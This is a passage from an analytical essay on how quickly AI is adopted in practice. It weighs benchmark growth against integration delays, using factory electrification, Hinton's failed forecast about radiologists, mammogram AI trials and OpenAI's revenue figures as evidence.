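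So the evidence is strong that horizons are shorter on real work than on METR's benchmark, but at best suggestive that they grow more slowly. The distinction greatly affects forecasts. If horizons on real work are 33 times shorter but grow at the same rate as METR's, real work is about five doublings behind, a delay of a year and a half at the recent pace or three years at the original one. If they instead double every five months while METR's double every 3.6, the ratio between them doubles about every 13 months, and extrapolations from the benchmark become steadily less accurate, even though AI would still be improving exponentially at real work. OpenAI could distinguish the two possibilities by setting aside a fixed sample of its researchers' tasks, with the context the researchers had at the time, and running each new model on it.

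## Integration into products: radiology since 2016

OpenAI's researchers can try a new agent as soon as it works, and few people are better at using one. In most workplaces, someone first has to turn the model into a product, and then the staff have to learn to use it and reorganize their work around it. Some people think the speed of this integration matters more than how fast the models improve. If they are right, a doubling time measured on benchmarks is a poor guide to when AI will change a hospital or a law firm.

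### The case for watching integration

*AI is a Linear — Not Exponential — Technology*, from the International Institute for Analytics around the end of 2018, makes an early version of the argument. AI supports tasks rather than whole jobs, so a company needs many separate projects before its performance changes much. The article also argues that if AI were exponential, it would have conquered the world in the 60 years since research began. That doesn't follow, because exponential growth can be slow or start from almost nothing. The article also never names the quantity that supposedly grows linearly. But its point that companies need many projects holds however fast the models improve.

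The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave the best-known version in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades. They distinguish between inventing methods, developing products and adopting those products, and argue that each has its own speed limits. In slides with the same title, Narayanan divides the process into four stages.

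| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding into the same ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Studies of how much the product helps | The gap between what a model can do and what it does reliably |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning time and safety |
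| Adaptation | Products personalised for each user | Economic indicators | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

Most of the measures in the earlier cases, such as loss, the ECI and METR's time horizon, belong to the first row. The slides also show how much the later rows can differ. About 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours, which would raise labour productivity by 0.125% to 0.875%. The gain is small because people use AI for so few of their working hours, even though these figures imply that it saves about a quarter of the time on that work.

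Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, say that readers who adopted their view because GPT-5 disappointed them had misunderstood it. They expect AI to have slow effects even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, so only data on AI use can test their view, and neither a weak model nor a breakthrough is evidence for or against it.

Their slogan for interpreting such data is "deployment is not diffusion". Nearly a year after reasoning models arrived in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of its users used one on any given day. GPT-5 then began switching to reasoning automatically, and use rose dramatically. The example also partly weakens their argument, because one product change removed an obstacle that had lasted nearly a year.

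### Factory electrification

Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent is the electric motor, which manufacturers probably first used to drive machinery in 1883. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes the factories of the time. A steam engine or water wheel turned long metal shafts hung from the ceiling, and leather belts carried the power down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The whole system turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop the entire factory.

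At first, factory owners replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept everything else. In a textile mill at Taftville, Connecticut, a single motor drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts and belts. Engineers later proposed giving each group of machines its own motor, and eventually each machine got one. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work and run only the ones they needed.

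In 1900, steam engines still provided about 80% of the power for driving machinery, but by 1929 electric motors provided about 78%. Output per hour of labour grew by 1.3% a year before 1919 and 3.1% a year afterwards. In Devine's figures, it rose by 12% between 1909 and 1919, then by 72% in the next ten years. So the largest gains came more than 35 years after the first motors, once factories had reorganised.

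Other things changed in the 1920s too, including the spread of the assembly line, so electrification doesn't deserve all the credit. It is also a single precedent, and people cite it because it was slow. Factory buildings last for decades, so owners had good reason to wait until one wore out, whereas a company can start using a new AI model the day it comes out. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this, but reply that instant access removes only one of the delays, since people still have to change how they work.

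### Hinton's forecast

Radiology looked easy for AI to take over because the images are digital, the tasks repeat, and researchers can compare a program's answers with confirmed diagnoses. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks helped make deep learning possible, said that "people should stop training radiologists now". In the longer quotation in Narayanan's slides, Hinton compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but hasn't yet looked down, and called it "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform them within five years.

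On narrow tests, the forecast about capability soon came true. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* describes CheXNet, a 2017 model trained on more than 100,000 chest X-rays. It detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of radiologists and could classify an image in under a second. By 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared more than 700 radiology models, about three quarters of all medical AI devices.

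The advice about training was wrong. American radiology programmes offered a record 1,208 training posts in 2025, 4% more than the year before, and vacancy rates were the highest ever. Radiologists earned $520,000 on average, 48% more than in 2015, but consumer prices rose by roughly a third over the same period, so the real increase was nearer 10%. *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez) gives the 2025 average as $571,000. The two averages differ by about as much as the whole real increase, so the safe conclusion is that pay has not fallen. *Geoffrey Hinton Could Perhaps Be Right About AI… but Wrong About Radiologists* (Dans, 2026) puts the rise in demand for radiologists since the forecast at 26%.

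None of this shows that AI made radiologists more valuable. The number of training posts limits the supply of radiologists, so an ageing population could push up pay and vacancies even without AI. The figures do show that AI hasn't reduced demand for radiologists enough to outweigh such pressures.

Commentators sometimes cite a different shortage, that of radiologic technologists, who operate the scanners. *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, 2026) reports that the San Francisco Bay Area has about 2,920 technologists, roughly 600 fewer than one would expect for a labour market of its size. Hinton's forecast was about radiologists, the doctors who interpret the images, so this shortage doesn't test it. The shortage does show that better image reading can only achieve so much, because somebody still has to position the patient and take the scan.

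American radiologists train for at least five years after medical school, so a doctor who began in 2016 could have qualified in 2021 at the earliest, when Hinton's five-year forecast ended. Anyone who took his advice gave up at least several years of very well-paid work. Hinton has since admitted that the job predictions were wrong, according to *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (Bolt, 2026), a column on a conservative news site.

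### What trials found

The longest record comes from mammograms, the X-rays that doctors use to screen for breast cancer. In the 1990s, companies developed software that marked suspicious areas on them. It did well in controlled experiments, and the FDA approved it in 1998. Researchers later analysed 430,000 mammograms from 43 American clinics, seven of which had adopted the software. Doctors at those seven did 20% more biopsies but found no more cancer.

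Mousa also describes a review of 27 trials and studies, which compared the software with having a second person read every image. The software didn't raise the detection rate, and doctors called 10% more patients back for further tests. A second human reader found more cancers and slightly reduced the number of callbacks.

The doctors' own behaviour may explain part of the failure. In a 2004 experiment, 20 specialists who read mammograms with the software's prompts found barely half of the cancers, while another group who read the same images without prompts found 68%. The gap was widest for cancers the software had missed, perhaps because doctors took the absence of a mark to mean that the image was clear. Knowable Magazine's *AI won't replace radiologists but will change their jobs* describes the same risk with current systems, as well as the risk that a doctor dismisses a correct answer.

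All of that software came before deep learning, and newer systems have done much better. In MASAI, a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, software first estimated how likely each mammogram was to show cancer. One radiologist then read the low-risk images and two read the high-risk ones. In results from 2025, radiologists using this approach found 29% more cancers and did 44% fewer readings than under the standard method, in which two radiologists read every image. The model was better than those of the 1990s, but the hospitals had also redesigned the procedure around it.

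The saving would not apply directly to the United States, where usually only one radiologist reads each mammogram. To cut the number of readings there, a hospital would have to let software clear some mammograms without a radiologist reading them.

### Obstacles in the hospital

Many hospitals' first problem is that their images differ from the training data. A model's accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points on images from another hospital, which may use slightly different equipment. One radiologist told Mousa about a model that labels surgical staples as bleeding because they make bright streaks on the scan. Developers often leave blurred images and uncertain diagnoses out of their training data, so the models learn from the cases that doctors already find easiest. Of the models cleared in 2024 whose developers reported the number of test sites, 38% had been tested at only one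 hospital.

Most of the tools also detect only one condition in one type of image, such as lung nodules in a chest CT scan. To cover even a modest part of a day's work, a radiologist would have to switch between dozens of them, and would get a list of separate answers instead of a description of the image. Stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer account for about 60% of the models but only a minority of scans.

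A better model does less to solve the problem of liability. The FDA demands much stronger evidence for software that works without a doctor, because one hidden defect could harm thousands of people. IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes, is one of the few products that meet the standard. It can be used only on adults not already diagnosed with the condition, and it must stop and refer the patient to a specialist if the photographs are poor. Many malpractice insurers refuse to cover a diagnosis that no doctor has reviewed, and one sells a policy with an "Absolute AI Exclusion". The maker of IDx-DR deals with this by promising to compensate clinics for the software's errors if the clinics follow the instructions.

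Payment rules can speed up adoption or slow it down. From 2001, the US government's Medicare programme paid $7 extra for each mammogram that a doctor read with the older software. By 2010 clinics were using it for about 74% of mammograms, even though doctors found no more cancer with it than without it. Medicare ended the bonus in 2018. But health insurers have been reluctant to pay when autonomous software reads a scan without a doctor, so a hospital that replaced a radiologist might save the salary but lose the fees for the readings.

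The mammogram bonus is a reason not to treat use of AI as proof of its value, and even use is hard to measure. Mousa cites a 2024 estimate that 48% of radiologists used AI at all, and AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* also puts the American figure at about half, but Dans says nearly all of them use it daily. Either use has grown very quickly or the surveys count different things, since "using AI" can include software that transcribes dictation. In a 2025 survey of people who had begun testing or deploying AI in radiology, only 19% reported a high degree of success.

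### The rest of the job

Radiologists do much more than read images. Researchers who followed staff radiologists at three hospitals in 2012 found that the radiologists spent 36% of their time reading images and the rest supervising scans, talking to other doctors and patients, teaching, and checking which scans colleagues had ordered.

Reading images takes about 36% of a radiologist's time, which limits how much AI can help by speeding it up. If AI made reading instantaneous and nothing else changed, the other work would take 64% of the current time, so each radiologist could handle at most 1/0.64, or about 1.56, times as many patients. A 44% cut in reading time would raise the number of patients by only about 19%.

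Demand for more scans could easily offset such gains. When Vancouver General Hospital replaced film with digital images, radiologists' productivity rose by 27% for ordinary X-rays and 98% for CT scans within a year, and no radiologists lost their jobs. As scans got faster across the United States, doctors ordered more of them, and the number per 1,000 insured patients rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008. Another 60% increase would use up all the time that perfect image-reading software could save.

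The 36% figure doesn't apply to every radiologist. A reader of Mousa's article objected that many now work remotely and have almost no contact with patients. If one of them spends 90% of the day reading images, the same calculation gives a tenfold gain, and demand for scans is unlikely to rise tenfold. People with the same job title can therefore differ widely in their exposure to AI.

These obstacles affect the growth rate in different ways. A developer who retrains an approved model needs new approval. If approval always took a year, the models in hospitals would improve at the same rate as those in the laboratory, but a year later. The rest of a radiologist's job limits the benefit from better reading of scans, however fast the models improve.

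### What radiology is evidence for

Mousa's first explanation for the survival of radiologists is that models perform worse in hospitals than on benchmarks. Narayanan, by contrast, writes in his slides that the growth of the profession "does not seem to be because of any identified capability" at which radiologists are better than AI. If Mousa is right, weak models caused much of the delay and better ones should shorten it, so the example gives less support to the idea that integration matters more than model progress.

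The two explanations probably applied at different times. The models had trouble with unfamiliar scanners and each did only a narrow task, but MASAI suggests that developers have made progress on these problems, at least for mammograms. The remaining obstacles would then be mostly rules, insurance and the rest of a radiologist's job. AuntMinnie quotes Mitchell Katz, the head of New York City's public hospitals, as saying that "a great deal of radiologists" could be replaced now. The article disagrees, but it says health system leaders see regulation as the obstacle.

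theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, thinks the whole dispute comes down to whether AI will eventually do everything people can do, and do it better. If it does, there will be no jobs left, and companies already have a method: they can pay people to record themselves doing a task and then train a model on the recordings. Radiology suggests that this leaves something out, because a medical licence and legal responsibility are not abilities. But legislators can change who may hold them, and the more money a rule costs, the more pressure they will be under to do so.

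Another critical essay, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. That is a fair objection to any argument based on the past decade, because a process that later transforms a profession can at first look much like one that never will.

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) allows for such a break, calling the framework correct and useful unless a discontinuity occurs, for example through AI that improves itself. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still expect human and organisational change to set the pace. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years. They add that the next question after finding such a bottleneck should be how to make trials faster.

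### Where integration has been fast

Software development is the clearest exception to slow integration. AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, a few years after the first widely used coding assistants appeared. Programmers can install a tool without asking a regulator, test its work in seconds and undo its mistakes. The laboratories also build the models they use. Radiologists have none of these advantages, so fast adoption in programming is little evidence of how quickly medicine will adopt AI.

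Narayanan concedes that AI is reaching software engineering and AI research before other fields. This matters a great deal for how fast models improve. If AI speeds up that research, slow integration in hospitals and elsewhere can delay the effects on most people's lives without slowing model improvement.

General models may also need less adaptation than narrow ones. Mousa expects that models trained for many tasks could cover more of a radiologist's work, so radiologists wouldn't have to switch between dozens of programs. A general model might be harder to approve, though, because a regulator can test a claim about lung nodules more easily than a claim to read any scan. Doctors may also be slow to adopt a ready-made product. In surveys by the American Medical Association, which Narayanan and Kapoor cite, the share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only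 from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. Chatbots have improved a lot since then, so those figures may be out of date.

Outside work, general chatbots have spread very quickly, and more than a billion people now use them. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months and 200 million a year later, and Evans reported more than 900 million weekly users in 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor dismissed a popular chart of the first two months because it counted curious early users and because growth then slowed, but growth continued after that.

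User numbers are easier to forecast than time horizons in one respect, because their ceiling is known. The world has a little over 8 billion people, so ChatGPT's weekly users can double at most about three more times. Hours of use, and what people do in them, could grow for much longer.

### Whether integration is easier to forecast

Revenue is a better measure of adoption than user numbers, because people pay only for something they expect to be useful. OpenAI's annualised revenue (a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve, or a similar calculation) was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026. Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that this figure had hardly changed in two months. OpenAI says it is growing rapidly.

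Until then it certainly was. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) that the company took in $10 billion in the third quarter, almost three times as much as a year earlier. If revenue had kept tripling every year, it would have grown from $50 billion to about $60 billion in two more months. Two flat months are too few to establish a plateau, since a price change or a few large contracts could produce them, but they show that a smooth extrapolation can be wrong by a sixth within two months.

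The starting figure was also uncertain. In September, many outlets reported annualised revenue of $70 billion. Axios later explained, in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026), that this figure had been adjusted upwards to count sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does. Comparing it with November's $50 billion would wrongly suggest that revenue had collapsed. The two definitions give figures that differ by a factor of 1.4, equivalent to nearly four months of growth at the earlier rate.

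Earlier forecasts of integration also have a poor record. The International Institute for Analytics cites a 2017 Deloitte survey in which 76% of American executives familiar with AI expected it to substantially transform their companies within three years. That period ended before ChatGPT was released. Cotra's forecast of AI companies' 2025 revenue, by contrast, was more than 40% too low.

Narayanan and Kapoor think technical capabilities are easier to predict than social effects. Their example is a 2021 essay by Daniel Kokotajlo about what the world would look like in 2026. They call its technical predictions "eerily accurate", but its predictions about society were mostly in the wrong direction, as Kokotajlo has conceded. When the *AI 2027* team asks them what 2027 will look like, they answer that it will be much like 2025. That may be sensible advice for most workplaces, but it includes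 no number that could be checked against the outcome.

Some parts of integration are nevertheless quite predictable. A forecaster in 2016 who ignored AI and assumed that radiologists' training posts and pay would keep rising slowly would have done much better than Hinton. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve slowly also improve most steadily, and the same may be true here. Salaries and staff numbers in a licensed profession change by a few percent a year, so even a crude forecast is rarely far off. By contrast, OpenAI's revenue, which was nearly tripling every year, is about as hard to forecast as the models are.
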